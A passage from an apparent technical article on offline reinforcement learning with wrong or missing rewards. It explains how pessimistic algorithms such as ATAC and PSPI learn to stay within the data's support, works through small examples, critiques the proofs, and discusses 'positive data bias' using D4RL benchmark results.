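Here $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $V^\pi_{\tilde r}(d_0)$ is the expected return on the data reward. The cost $c_\mu$ is 1 for each step outside the data support and 0 for each step inside it. Because the cost is never negative, its expected total can be at most zero only if the policy has no chance of leaving the support. The problem is therefore to maximize the expected return on the data reward without ever leaving the data support.

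Policies that meet the constraint are *survival policies*. At least one exists because, under single-policy concentrability, the data covers everything the optimal policy does. The true reward does not appear in the problem, so whether the solution performs well on the real task depends on the data.

Li and colleagues first state the claim informally in Proposition 1. If an algorithm is pessimistic enough, its policy earns nearly as much data reward as the best survival policy and rarely leaves the data's support. The error shrinks as the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. None of the algorithms has a constraint in its code that keeps the policy within the support.

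With zero rewards, the objective is always zero, so every survival policy is a solution. With negated rewards, the solution is the survival policy that earns the least true reward. PSPI's robot apparently learned to stand still on hopper-medium-replay, which is close to this solution because only hopping backwards would have earned less true reward without a fall.

The support is a set of state-action pairs, not whole trajectories, so a survival policy can stitch together pieces of many recorded trajectories. This may explain why the hopper trained with ATAC stayed up much longer than the one in the data.

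### An example with two branches

In a simple example, the discount factor is 0.9 and the start state has two logged actions. One leads down a branch that ends after two steps in a state with no further logged data. The other leads into a loop of logged states that the program can repeat forever. A pessimistic algorithm gives the state at the end of the short branch a very low value, called the *floor*.

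Suppose the floor is −10 and all rewards are zero. The short branch is then worth

$$0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times (-10) = -8.1,$$

and the loop is worth 0. The policy picks the loop, although the rewards say nothing in its favour.

Suppose every step has a reward of −1. The loop is worth $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$. The short branch is also worth $-1 - 0.9 - 8.1 = -10$, so the preference for the loop disappears. Lowering the floor to −20 restores that preference.

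| Reward per step | Floor | Short branch | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −8.1 | 0 |
| −1 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| −1 | −20 | −18.1 | −10 |

The floor must therefore lie below the worst return possible in the data. Otherwise, if the rewards are low enough, the program will choose actions outside the data because their estimated value is higher than that of staying within it. A value is low only relative to the rewards in the log, which is one reason the size of a wrong reward matters as well as its direction.

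Even a floor of −12 may not be low enough if the short branch gives high rewards before it ends. Suppose its two steps give +1 each while the loop still gives −1 per step. The short branch is then worth $1.9 - 9.72 = -7.82$, which is more than the loop is worth. To prevent this, the floor has to be below about −14.7. If the branch gives +1 per step for 20 steps, the floor has to be below about −155, because discounting shrinks a penalty 20 steps away.

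*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies the same question for ordinary control problems, in which a designer adds a penalty for entering a known set of failure states. It proves that, for any penalty above some finite threshold, every optimal policy of the penalised problem avoids failure whenever possible and is the best of the policies that do. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that any trajectory that can no longer avoid failure must fail within a bounded time.

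The threshold that Massiani and colleagues derive contains the factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$, where $T_f$ is the longest time a doomed trajectory can last, so it grows exponentially with the delay. For the two branches with −1 per step, their formula gives a penalty of 9 on top of the ordinary reward of −1, which is the same threshold of −10. They warn that very large penalties can make the numerical problem ill-conditioned, which is a practical reason not to go much lower than necessary.

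The code for ATAC and PSPI sets a lower limit on the critic's training targets:

$$V_{\min} = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\min(-1, \tilde r_{\min}),$$

where $\tilde r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward in the data. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of −1 this gives −20, the floor that worked in the table. With hopper's $\gamma = 0.99$ it gives −200 or lower. This limit only allows the values to fall that far. The adversarial critic has to push them there.

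PSPI's critic finds the lowest values that still fit the data. Around a logged loop of $k$ steps with zero rewards, the Bellman equation requires $f = \gamma^k f$, and the only solution is $f = 0$, so the critic can't lower the value of the loop. At the end of the short branch, no data constrains the value, and the critic can drop it to the lowest value allowed. The Bellman equation then carries the low value back to the start, so the algorithm doesn't need a separate marker for where the log ends.

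### A grid world with a key and lava

Li and colleagues built a grid world small enough that readers can follow the whole calculation. An agent on a five-by-five grid can move forward, turn left or turn right, and it has 20 time steps to reach a key. The true reward is +1 for first reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other move. Once at the key, the agent can stay there without penalty.

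The log contains 500 episodes. In 100 of them the agent takes the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it walks into the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, but the successful episodes continue at the key until time runs out. Li and colleagues trained agents on this log with the true reward and with the three wrong ones.

The offline algorithm was PEVI, a count-based method that Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) introduced in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*. PEVI works backwards from the last time step. For each state and action, it averages the logged reward plus the next state's value, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and clips the result to fixed limits. It then picks the action with the highest value. In the grid-world version, $\beta$ scales the count penalty. An action that never occurs in the log at a given state and time step gets the lower limit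 as its value there.

| Reward in the log | Behaviour cloning | PEVI |
|---|---|---|
| True | −1.19 | 0.92 |
| Zero | −1.19 | 0.92 |
| Random | −1.19 | 0.92 |
| Negated | −1.19 | 0.92 |

The scores are returns on the true reward, and the highest possible score is 0.92. PEVI reached the key every time, while behaviour cloning copied the majority behaviour in the data and walked into the lava.

The zero-reward case works like the two branches. The log contains no continuation from the state reached by touching the lava, so PEVI assigns that state the floor value, which propagates back along the route to the lava. The log covers the whole route to the key, so that route has a value of zero, apart from the small count penalties. Because the environment is deterministic, the floor is enough for success without the count penalty.

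Jin and colleagues set the floor on all values at zero, which is sensible in their setting because their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so zero is the worst possible return. That floor would have failed here. With zero rewards, both routes would be worth zero. With negated rewards, touching lava gives a reward of +1 and reaching the key gives −1, so the agent would walk into the lava.

Li and colleagues instead set the floor to the lowest possible return under the reward in use, minus 1 and minus a further $\beta$ for each remaining time step. For the negated reward, this floor is −2 if $\beta = 0$. The lava route is then worth $1 - 2 = -1$, plus 0.01 for each move on the way, and the key route is worth −0.92. The key route's advantage is therefore at most 0.08, but it grows with $\beta$.

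This example demonstrates the mechanism on a dataset made to suit it. The only full-length episodes in the data are perfect ones, so an agent with an incentive to stay within the data will reach the key.

### Why behaviour cloning lacks the incentive

Behaviour cloning also stays close to the data, but it lacks the incentive that pessimism creates. It chooses actions that the log contains in the present state, without accounting for whether the log contains anything useful in the next state.

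In the two-branch example, suppose 80% of the recordings take the short branch. A cloned policy will take it 80% of the time, or always if it picks the most common action. The data covers each of its steps until the recordings end, and after that it has nothing to copy. Pessimistic value estimates already differ at the fork, with −8.1 for the short branch and 0 for the other, whatever the percentages.

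Massiani and colleagues define the *viability kernel*, a term from control theory, as the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A state outside the kernel may not be a failure itself, but every path from it leads to one. A policy that only avoids failure at the next step can therefore enter a state from which failure is unavoidable. If leaving the data counts as failure, the survival policies are those that never leave the corresponding kernel. The short branch lies outside this kernel from the first step, even though its logged actions are within the data's support.

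A hopper leaning too far forward is a similar case. The log may contain many such postures shortly before a fall, each with a recorded action that cloning copies. A pessimistic critic assigns a low value to whatever follows the end of the recording, and repeated Bellman updates pass that low value back to the leaning posture and then to the actions that led to it. The policy can then act early enough to avoid the lean. This would explain why ATAC, even with zero rewards, kept the robot up so much longer than cloning did on hopper-medium.

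Cloning can stay within the data for a long time if the data meets a stronger condition. Li and colleagues give the example of a log that contains only complete trajectories, without interventions or timeouts. Every recorded action in such a log leads to a state with another recorded action, so looking one step ahead is enough, at least for a policy that copies perfectly.

### From pessimism to the constraint

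The examples suggest that a low enough value outside the data acts as a constraint. Proposition 2, the formal version of Proposition 1, proves it for a whole class of algorithms. The proof starts by turning the constraint into a fine. For a number $\lambda \ge 0$, consider

$$V^\pi_{\tilde r}(d_0) - \lambda V^\pi_{c_\mu}(d_0) = V^\pi_{\tilde r - \lambda c_\mu}(d_0).$$

The left side is the *Lagrangian*, the standard way to handle constraints in optimisation. The right side is the return under the reward $\tilde r - \lambda c_\mu$, which subtracts $\lambda$ for every step outside the data. The two sides are equal because returns are sums of rewards.

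The penalty $c_\mu$ is zero on every state-action pair in the data support, so the penalized reward equals the data reward there. Labelling the log with either reward therefore gives the same log, and an algorithm that sees only the log must produce the same policy for both. If the algorithm is guaranteed to do well on every reward that could have produced this log, it must also do well on the penalized reward, even though the penalty never appears in the data.

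Li and colleagues call this guarantee *admissibility*. For a number $R \ge 0$, let $\mathcal{R}_R(\tilde r)$ be the set of rewards $\bar r$ that equal $\tilde r$ on the support and take any values between $-R$ and 1 elsewhere. An algorithm is $R$-admissible if, with high probability, its policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\max_{\bar r \in \mathcal{R}_R(\tilde r)} \Big[V^{\pi}_{\bar r}(d_0) - V^{\hat\pi}_{\bar r}(d_0)\Big] \le \mathcal{E}(\pi,\mu)$$

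for every comparison policy $\pi$. The bound $\mathcal{E}(\pi,\mu)$ must shrink to zero with more data whenever the data covers $\pi$. So the algorithm has to compete with every covered policy, even if the world outside the data turns out to be as bad as $-R$ per step. An optimistic guess about untried actions would fail this test, because one of the rewards in the set makes those actions terrible. The larger $R$ is, the more pessimistic the algorithm has to be.

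The remaining step is to find a large enough penalty. Li and colleagues loosen the constraint to allow a total expected cost of $\delta$ instead of zero. Let $\kappa(\delta)$ be the most extra data reward that a policy can gain from this allowance, and let $K$ be an upper bound on $\kappa(\delta)$. The optimal multiplier $\lambda_\delta$ of the loosened problem is then at most $\kappa(\delta)/\delta$, and so at most $K/\delta$. Intuitively, the multiplier measures the extra reward per unit of allowance, and using the whole allowance $\delta$ gains at most $\kappa(\delta)$.

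The proof uses a fine one unit higher than this price:

$$r^\dagger = \tilde r - (\lambda_\delta + 1)c_\mu .$$

Since $\tilde r$ is at least −1, $r^\dagger$ is at least $-(K/\delta + 2)$. A $(K/\delta+2)$-admissible algorithm therefore does well on $r^\dagger$, which gives two bounds.

One bound is about the data reward. Let $\pi^\dagger$ be the best survival policy. It never leaves the data, so it never pays the fine, and its return is the same under $r^\dagger$ as under $\tilde r$. The learned policy may pay fines, so its return under $r^\dagger$ is at most its return under $\tilde r$. Hence

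$$V^{\pi^\dagger}_{\tilde r}(d_0) - V^{\hat\pi}_{\tilde r}(d_0) \le V^{\pi^\dagger}_{r^\dagger}(d_0) - V^{\hat\pi}_{r^\dagger}(d_0) \le o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ stands for an error that vanishes as the dataset grows. The learned policy earns almost as much data reward as the best survival policy.

The other bound is about leaving the data:

$$V^{\hat\pi}_{c_\mu}(d_0) \le \delta + \kappa(\delta) + o(1).$$

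The extra unit in the penalty matters because at $\lambda_\delta$ itself, a policy that leaves the data may do exactly as well as one that stays. Massiani and colleagues give a small example in which a critical penalty of 10 makes every probability of failing, from 0 to 1, equally good. Raising the penalty by 1 breaks such ties, because a policy then loses one more point for each unit of cost.

With penalty weight $\lambda_\delta$, no policy scores higher than the optimum of the loosened problem. If the learned policy exceeds the allowance $\delta$, then with weight $\lambda_\delta + 1$ it must score below that optimum by at least the excess. By admissibility, the learned policy scores at most $o(1)$ below $\pi^\dagger$ on $r^\dagger$, and the optimum of the loosened problem is at most $\kappa(\delta)$ better than $\pi^\dagger$. The excess is therefore at most $\kappa(\delta) + o(1)$.

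Both bounds assume that the data covers $\pi^\dagger$ with a finite density ratio. For the penalty for leaving the data to be small, $\kappa(\delta)$ must also shrink to zero with $\delta$, which rules out problems where a tiny chance of leaving the data brings a large gain. With an infinite horizon, $\kappa(\delta)$ may not shrink to zero, because a policy that leaves the data very late incurs almost no penalty after discounting.

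The theorem can require much more pessimism than ATAC's code allows. For rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa$ can be as large as 200. With $\delta = 1$, which corresponds to spending 1% of discounted time outside the data, the theorem requires $R = 202$ in the worst case. ATAC's critic would then need to represent values as low as $-R/(1-\gamma) = -20{,}200$, but its code stops at −200 for such rewards. If −200 is treated as the lower end of the theory's value range, it corresponds to $R = 2$. This meets the requirement only if $K = 0$, meaning that a policy can't gain any data reward by leaving the data. Zero rewards satisfy this condition, but negated and random rewards generally don't. The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, so the good results with negated rewards don't contradict the theorem, but it doesn't guarantee them at the settings Li and colleagues used.

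### The fine when episodes have a fixed length

If every episode lasts at most $H$ steps and there is no discounting, Li and colleagues give an explicit fine. Their Proposition 4 says that $\lambda = 2H+1$ is enough and that

$$\kappa(\delta) \le \min\{2H,\ (2H+1)\delta\}.$$

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, returns over $H$ steps lie between $-H$ and $H$. Suppose each step outside the data incurs a penalty of $2H+1$. A policy that leaves the data for at least one step then gets at most $H - (2H+1) = -H-1$, which is less than the $-H$ that even the worst survival policy gets. For the 20-step grid world, a penalty of 41 per step would therefore be enough.

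This argument has a gap when the environment is random. The proof relies on the claim that if a policy's expected number of steps outside the data is positive, it is at least 1. That is true if the policy is certain to leave the data, but it can be false if the policy only might. Suppose $H = 20$, and a program must choose between a logged routine with a reward of −1 per step and a logged action that leads to +1 per step but has a 1% chance of putting the program outside the data for the remaining 19 steps. The second option has an expected 0.19 steps outside the data, so with a penalty of 41 per step, the expected penalty is about 7.8, while the gain in reward is 40. The penalty is therefore too small to keep the program within the data.

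The result holds in deterministic environments like the grid world. With random transitions and finitely many states and actions, some larger penalty still works, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and one of those that might leave the data has the smallest chance of doing so. The penalty needed depends on how small that chance is, so it can't be calculated from $H$ alone.

### Which algorithms have the property

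Li and colleagues list nine algorithms as admissible. The list includes ATAC, PSPI, two older model-free families, and four methods that first learn a model of the environment from the log. Each is admissible for a given $R$ only if one of its settings is large enough.

| Algorithm | How it is pessimistic | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| ATAC, PSPI | a critic that picks low values consistent with the data | value range at least $R/(1-\gamma)$ |
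| ARMOR, CPPO | a learned model chosen to make the policy look bad | reward range at least $R$ |
| VI-LCB | penalties based on counts | value range at least $R/(1-\gamma)$ |
| MOPO | penalties where the learned model is uncertain | value range at least $R/(1-\gamma)$, with penalties of that order outside the data |
| PPI, PQI | pruning of rare state-action pairs | value range at least $R/(1-\gamma)$ |
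| MOReL | a model that sends unknown pairs to a penalised state, forever | penalty of at least $R$ per step |

The variety of algorithms supports the view that the incentive comes from pessimism in general, not from one particular design. However, the proofs cover only finite numbers of states and actions, and Li and colleagues altered some of the algorithms to make the proofs work. For example, they allowed negative values where the originals assumed rewards of zero or more, and they had MOReL and MOPO learn the reward. They describe how a proof for MOPO would go but don't include it.

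The entry for PPI and PQI looks doubtful. As Li and colleagues write them, these algorithms multiply the value of a rare state-action pair by zero. This is pessimistic when all values are positive, as in the original versions, but not when values can be negative. In the two-branch example with a reward of −1 per step, the short branch would be worth −1.9, so the algorithms would prefer it to the loop, which is worth −10. Replacing the zero with the lowest allowed value would presumably fix this.

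CQL, IQL and the Decision Transformer are not on the list. Li and colleagues say that the list is incomplete, so the three may still have the incentive, but no theorem establishes this. The effect is plausibly weaker for IQL because it avoids evaluating untried actions instead of giving them low values, so nothing forces the value down where a recording breaks off. The Decision Transformer has no values to pass back, so its training doesn't penalise a familiar action for leading out of the data later.

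## When staying within the data means doing the task well

A policy can stay within its data and still be useless, like the one that apparently learned to stand still on hopper-medium-replay. That dataset contained enough standing and hopping for a policy to do either forever, so an incentive to stay within the data doesn't favor one over the other.

Survival therefore leads to good behaviour only if no policy can behave badly and still survive while staying within the data. Li and colleagues call this property *positive data bias*. A dataset has it if policies that stay within the data and do well on the data reward also do well on the true reward.

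### The definition

Let $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ be a class of rewards that the log might contain, such as the zero, random and negated ones. For a data reward $\tilde r$, let $\Pi^\dagger_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ be the set of policies that come within $\delta$ of the best survival policy's data reward and have an expected cost of at most $\delta$ for leaving the data. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm ends up with a policy from this set. The data distribution $\mu$ is *$1/\epsilon$-positively biased* if

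$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi^\dagger_{\tilde r}(\delta)} \Big[V^{\pi^*}_r(d_0)-V^{\pi}_r(d_0)\Big]\ \le\ \epsilon+O(\delta)\qquad\text{for all }\delta\ge 0 .$$

For the most harmful reward in the class, the worst policy that approximately solves the constrained problem can fall short of the optimal true return by at most $\epsilon$ plus a term that vanishes with $\delta$. The strength of the bias is $1/\epsilon$, so a smaller $\epsilon$ means a stronger bias, and $\epsilon = 0$ means an infinite one. Li and colleagues assume true rewards between 0 and 1, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ no policy can fall short by more than 100, and every log has a bias of at least 0.01.

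Under the definition, the zero reward is as dangerous as the negated one, because every survival policy solves the zero-reward problem and $\epsilon$ has to allow for the worst of them. Real algorithms can do better than this worst case when the reward is zero, because nothing pushes them towards the worst policy.

For wrong rewards like these, positive data bias means every policy that stays within the data is close to optimal. When the errors in the reward are milder, the requirements on the data are weaker.

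### Rewards that rank the covered policies correctly

A data reward can look quite different from the true reward and still be harmless. In *potential-based shaping*, a developer picks any function $h(s)$ of the state and adds $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ to each reward, usually to give the learner hints. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel:

$$\big(\gamma h(s_1) - h(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma h(s_2) - h(s_1)\big) + \dots = -h(s_0).$$

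Suppose $h$ is 1 at some landmark and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Reaching the landmark earns a bonus of 0.99. A robot that then stays there forever loses 0.01 per step. These losses add up to 1 from the moment of arrival, or 0.99 after discounting by one more step, so they cancel the bonus. The total reward changes by the same amount for every policy that starts in the same state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

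Li and colleagues' Proposition 3 also allows some error. If the data reward differs from a shaped version of the true reward by at most $\epsilon_1$ on every state-action pair in the data, the data is $(1-\gamma)/(2\epsilon_1)$-positively biased. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and errors of up to 0.01 per step, the solution falls short by at most 2 points out of 100. Outside the data, the reward can be wrong by any finite amount, because a policy that stays within the data never collects it. Online training lacks this protection because the program may explore its way to states where the wrong reward is high.

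Negating the reward reverses the ranking of policies, which is harmless only if the policies covered by the data are all about equally good.

### Data from an optimal policy

Data from an optimal policy is one such case. Proposition 3 gives it an infinite bias for every reward between −1 and 1. The proof uses the *performance difference lemma*, a standard identity that splits a policy's shortfall into losses at individual steps:

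$$(1-\gamma)\big[V^{\pi^*}_r(d_0)-V^{\pi}_r(d_0)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[V^*_r(s)-Q^*_r(s,a)\big].$$

The term on the right is the value lost by taking action $a$ instead of the best action in that state. This loss is zero for every action an optimal policy takes, and therefore for every action in its log. A survival policy built from those actions is therefore also optimal.

If the behaviour policy is only nearly optimal, the proof also requires it to be deterministic. The log then contains one action per state, so a survival policy has to copy the behaviour policy exactly, whatever the reward is. This is also a case of shaping, because with one action per state, setting $h = V^\pi_r - V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ turns the true reward into any given data reward on the whole log.

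Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) reached a similar conclusion about expert data through experiments in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They replaced the rewards in D4RL logs with zero or the log's average reward, then trained several algorithms on them. Their published comparison uses AWR (advantage-weighted regression), which copies logged actions and gives more weight to those that turned out well. On halfcheetah-expert, AWR earned a return of 468 with the true rewards, 493 with zeros and 511 with the average. Shin and colleagues explain this by showing that AWR with zero rewards reduces to behaviour cloning, which is enough when the data comes from an expert.

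The hopper-expert result is weaker evidence because AWR did badly there even with the true rewards, so wrong rewards had little room to lower its score. It scored 572 with the true rewards, 617 with the average reward and 428 with zero rewards, while D4RL's reference expert scores about 3,234.

### Length bias

The logged behaviour in hopper-medium scores only 44, so expert data can't explain success there. The dataset does have *length bias*, meaning its longer trajectories are closer to optimal. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so clumsy policies produce short trajectories.

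Li and colleagues point out that ordinary data collection often has the same effect. Engineers have limited time, so they stop and reset a robot that is clearly making no progress. In dangerous settings, people step in before an accident. A pessimistic algorithm avoids situations where recordings end early, so it also avoids the behaviour that made someone stop recording.

Proposition 3 covers length bias as well, but its premise is that any policy that stays within the data is nearly optimal, which is almost the conclusion. Li and colleagues add two conditions that are easier to check. Either one is enough:

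- Every logged step earns a reward within $\epsilon'$ of the maximum. If the maximum is 1 and no logged step earns less than 0.95, any policy that stays within the data earns at least 95 out of 100.
- Every logged action loses at most $\epsilon'$ in value compared with the best action in its state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of 0.05 per step adds up to at most 5.

They describe the grid world and most of the hopper and walker2d logs as meeting these conditions. Taken literally, the grid world fails both, because most of its episodes contain a step into the lava, which loses far more than any small $\epsilon'$. A weaker condition in the same appendix fits better. It lets a logged action be as bad as you like, so long as the action also makes it much harder to remain within the data. Only actions that add less than $\alpha$ to the unavoidable cost of leaving the data have to be good, losing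 at most $\beta$ each. A policy with an expected cost of at most $\delta$ then falls short by at most

$$\frac{\beta+\delta/\alpha}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the grid world, stepping into the lava ends the recording immediately, so the log can include that step without harm.

### Good long recordings are not quite enough

Proposition 5 gives a simpler test for tasks with a fixed horizon of $H$ steps. If every full-length recording comes within $H\epsilon'$ of the optimal return, the data should be $1/(H\epsilon')$-positively biased, even if shorter recordings are arbitrarily bad. The test fits the grid world because all of its full-length episodes are perfect.

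The proof has a gap, though, because its premise is about whole recorded trajectories, while a survival policy can stitch together pieces of different ones. Suppose a task has ten steps. At each step, a good action earns 1, a bad action earns 0, and both lead to the same next state. The log comes from ten policies, each of which takes the bad action at a different step and the good action at the other nine. Every recording is full-length and earns 9 out of 10, so by Proposition 5, the shortfall should be at most 1. But the log contains a bad action at every step, so a policy that always takes the bad action never leaves the data, and it earns 0. With a negated reward, a pessimistic algorithm would look for that policy.

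The condition on individual actions handles this example correctly. Each bad action loses 1, so the condition allows for a total loss of 10.

To look for length bias in practice, Li and colleagues plotted the length of every D4RL trajectory against its score. They list hopper-random and hopper-medium among the logs with a strong length bias, yet in ATAC's best result on hopper-random, the robot apparently did little more than stand. A correlation between length and score is therefore too weak a test. The behaviour that lets the agent survive longest also has to be good in absolute terms, and the hopper-random log contains no good hopping.

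### Why this differs from expert data

Imitation learning usually assumes that the data comes from an expert. A dataset can satisfy this assumption without having positive data bias, and vice versa.

The grid-world log is bad data with a strong positive bias. Most of its episodes end in the lava, but an agent can stay within the data only by going to the key.

The opposite case is an expert who occasionally takes a bad action. Suppose a good action earns 1, a bad action earns 0, neither affects the next state, and the expert takes the bad action 1% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's return is 99 out of 100, as is the return of a clone that copies the same frequencies. But with enough recordings, the data contains the bad action at every state, so always taking it is a survival policy with a return of 0. This log therefore has the weakest possible bias, even though it is almost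 perfect for imitation.

The example treats data support as all or nothing, so an action taken 1% of the time counts as fully covered. This affects real algorithms less, because a count-based penalty is larger for rarer actions and ATAC's critic compares the policy with the actions that are common in the log. Theory and practice differ greatly in Meta-World, because most of the recordings there contain Gaussian noise, which can produce any action. With unlimited data, the support would contain nearly everything the arm can do. The good results on some of those tasks must therefore depend on how *thinly* the log covers bad behaviour, which the definition doesn't measure, as well as on how the logs record reaching the goal.

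### How more coverage can help or hurt

Adding new behaviour to a log can only enlarge the set of survival policies, so the best policy in the set may get better and the worst may get worse. With the true reward, a pessimistic algorithm looks for the best one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* explains that pessimism lets an algorithm do about as well as any policy that the data covers well, so wider data can lead to a better result. If the reward is negated, the algorithm looks for the worst policy in the set, and wider data can make the result worse.

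The halfcheetah logs are the cleanest test of this because episode length can't affect the results. The medium-expert log appears to be an equal mix of the medium and expert logs, since its average score is midway between theirs. The table shows scores with the true reward, then scores with the negated reward.

| halfcheetah log | ATAC | PSPI | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 51.2 → 41.4 | 49.4 → 42.8 | 50.0 → 34.7 | 57.2 → 42.7 |
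| medium-expert | 91.5 → 41.0 | 86.7 → 42.2 | 94.8 → 37.9 | 75.2 → 42.4 |
| expert | 94.0 → 93.1 | 94.6 → 93.5 | 96.8 → 89.3 | 92.3 → 94.0 |

The bottom two rows show that diluting expert data with medium data lowers scores by 2 to 17 points if the reward is right, but by 51 or 52 points with all four algorithms if the reward is negated. In the top two rows, adding expert data to medium data raises the true-reward scores by 18 to 45 points but barely changes the negated-reward scores, so the expert half of the data is useful only if the reward identifies it.

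The pattern is similar for the more varied medium-replay logs. With the true reward, ATAC scores higher on hopper-medium-replay than on hopper-medium, but with the negated reward it scores far lower. On walker2d, the score with the true reward hardly changes (86.8 and 85.7), but the score with the negated reward falls from 72.7 to 42.3. This comparison is less controlled, because a replay log isn't just the medium log with more data added.

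Li and colleagues conclude that a diverse dataset can hurt when no good reward is available.

### The case for exploratory data

This goes against the common advice that offline data should be as varied as possible, which Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) argue for in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*. They collected data with programs that explore without a task reward, for example by seeking out states they predict badly. They then labelled each transition with the reward for a chosen task and trained five algorithms on the result.

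In one experiment, Yarats and colleagues taught a simulated walker to stand, walk, run and flip, using either exploratory data or the training history of an agent that had learned to stand. TD3, an online algorithm with nothing designed to keep it near the data, did 106% better on average with the exploratory data. Replacing a quarter of a task-specific log with exploratory data gave nearly the full benefit on new tasks. TD3 also beat the specialised offline algorithms on most of the exploratory logs. Yarats and colleagues suggest that such varied data leaves fewer untried actions whose value the algorithm must guess, and gives it more pieces of behaviour to combine.

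These results don't conflict with those of Li and colleagues, because Yarats and colleagues put the correct reward on every transition before training. Their experiments show how useful varied data is when the correct rewards are available. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) similarly finds that offline learning from sufficiently noisy, suboptimal data can beat cloning from expert data, especially on long tasks. Noise adds bad actions to the data along with useful ones, so this advantage also depends on a reward that distinguishes the two.

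Shin and colleagues tested both sides of the trade-off. In a D4RL maze whose log consists of trips between random points, AWR's return fell from 104 with the true rewards to about 55 with zero or average rewards. The trips cover the whole maze, so a policy can stay within the data without heading for the target. But varied data also let them teach behaviour that nobody had recorded. They made 1,000 random recordings of a cart with a pole attached, each 200 steps long whatever the pole did, and learned rewards from a person's choices between short clips. From the same log they trained one policy that spun the pole clockwise for 128 of the 200 steps and another that spun it counter-clockwise for 190. The recordings averaged about 72 steps in each direction.

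No log could make both of these policies robust to a wrong reward. If every policy that stays within the data spins the pole clockwise, the data has a positive bias for the clockwise task and rules out the other. Li and colleagues warn that a log's bias can conflict with what the user wants, and then even the right reward won't help.

Varied data is better if you can compute a reliable reward for every transition, or if you want to teach several tasks from one log. If you have one task and don't trust the reward, a narrow log in which someone stopped bad behaviour early is safer.

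### Estimating the bias

Nobody can list all the survival policies of a hopper, so Li and colleagues propose an estimate based on training runs, their Equation 3:

$$\text{estimated positive bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min\{J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{rand}},J_{\text{neg}}\},\,0\}} .$$

$J_{\text{zero}}$, $J_{\text{rand}}$ and $J_{\text{neg}}$ are the true returns of an algorithm trained on the three wrong rewards, and $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the optimal return. The denominator plays the role of $\epsilon$, and the numerator makes different tasks comparable. Taking normalized scores as the returns and 100 as the optimum, ATAC's results give these estimates:

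| Log | Lowest score with a wrong reward | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-random | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| hopper-random | 18.4 | 1.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 41.0 | 1.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 41.4 | 1.7 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 48.1 | 1.9 |
| walker2d-medium | 72.7 | 3.7 |
| hopper-medium | 91.5 | 11.8 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 92.4 | 13.2 |
| hopper-expert | 110.7 | infinite |

The scale is very uneven. A useless policy scores 1, one half as good as the optimum scores 2, and most of the range lies in the last few points below 100.

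The estimate also gives halfcheetah-medium and halfcheetah-medium-expert the same value, even though wrong rewards do much more damage on the second log. It misses this difference because it compares wrong-reward scores with the optimum and not with the true-reward score. Shin and colleagues' measure of degradation does use the true-reward score, and applying the same idea to ATAC's zero-reward results gives a loss of 16% on halfcheetah-medium and 49% on halfcheetah-medium-expert. With this method, however, an algorithm that makes poor use of the true reward appears not to need it. Shin and colleagues found no degradation on hopper-medium-replay, but AWR's return there with the true reward is equivalent to a normalized score of only about 33, compared with ATAC's 101.5.

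A bigger problem is that Equation 3 is supposed to measure the data, but its value depends heavily on the algorithm. For hopper-medium, it is 11.8 with ATAC, 8.6 with PSPI, 2.7 with the Decision Transformer, 2.1 with IQL and 1.6 with CQL. For hopper-expert, it is infinity with ATAC and 1.0 with CQL. The bias looks too small if the algorithm fails to stay within the data, and it can look too large if the algorithm ignores rewards and so never searches for the bad survival policies. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, the value is 4.6 with the Decision Transformer and 1.7 with ATAC.

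Tuning with the true reward also inflates the estimates, because the definition concerns the *worst* policy that solves the constrained problem. The formula itself requires true returns, so someone who has only logged data with doubtful rewards can't calculate it. Li and colleagues leave it to future work to measure the bias without running offline reinforcement learning.

### Is the explanation circular?

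Equation 3 can't explain why ATAC succeeds with wrong rewards on hopper-medium, because it is calculated from that success. The definition itself has a milder version of the same problem. For a zero reward, it amounts to assuming that every policy that stays within the data does well. The only other step in explaining the algorithm's success is that it stays within the data, so most of the explanation is already in the assumption.

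The condition still has content. Its definition refers only to the task, the data and the class of rewards, so one can sometimes check it without training anything. Proposition 3 derives it from facts about how the data was collected, such as the log coming from an optimal policy. The condition also makes falsifiable predictions. One is that adding mediocre data to an expert log will ruin its robustness to a negated reward while doing much less harm with the true one, which happened with all four algorithms in the halfcheetah table.

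The predictions are less exact for the hopper. Nobody has worked out $\epsilon$ for hopper-medium, and it can't be read from the plot of length against score, which shows only the recorded trajectories, not those a policy could stitch together from them. The log may contain enough slow hopping for a policy that survives but scores badly, which ATAC didn't find.

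## How the recording of episode endings decides what survival means

A survival policy never reaches a point where the logged data ends. Where those points lie depends partly on how the people who made the log recorded episode endings. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of design choices for simulated walking robots, lists the handling of episode endings among the choices that affect the final policy and notes that researchers often don't document it.

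### Three kinds of ending

An episode can end in failure (the hopper falls), in success (the arm opens the drawer) or because time runs out. Unlike a fall or a success, a time limit usually isn't an event in the task, because the robot could have carried on and the researchers stopped it only to start a new episode.

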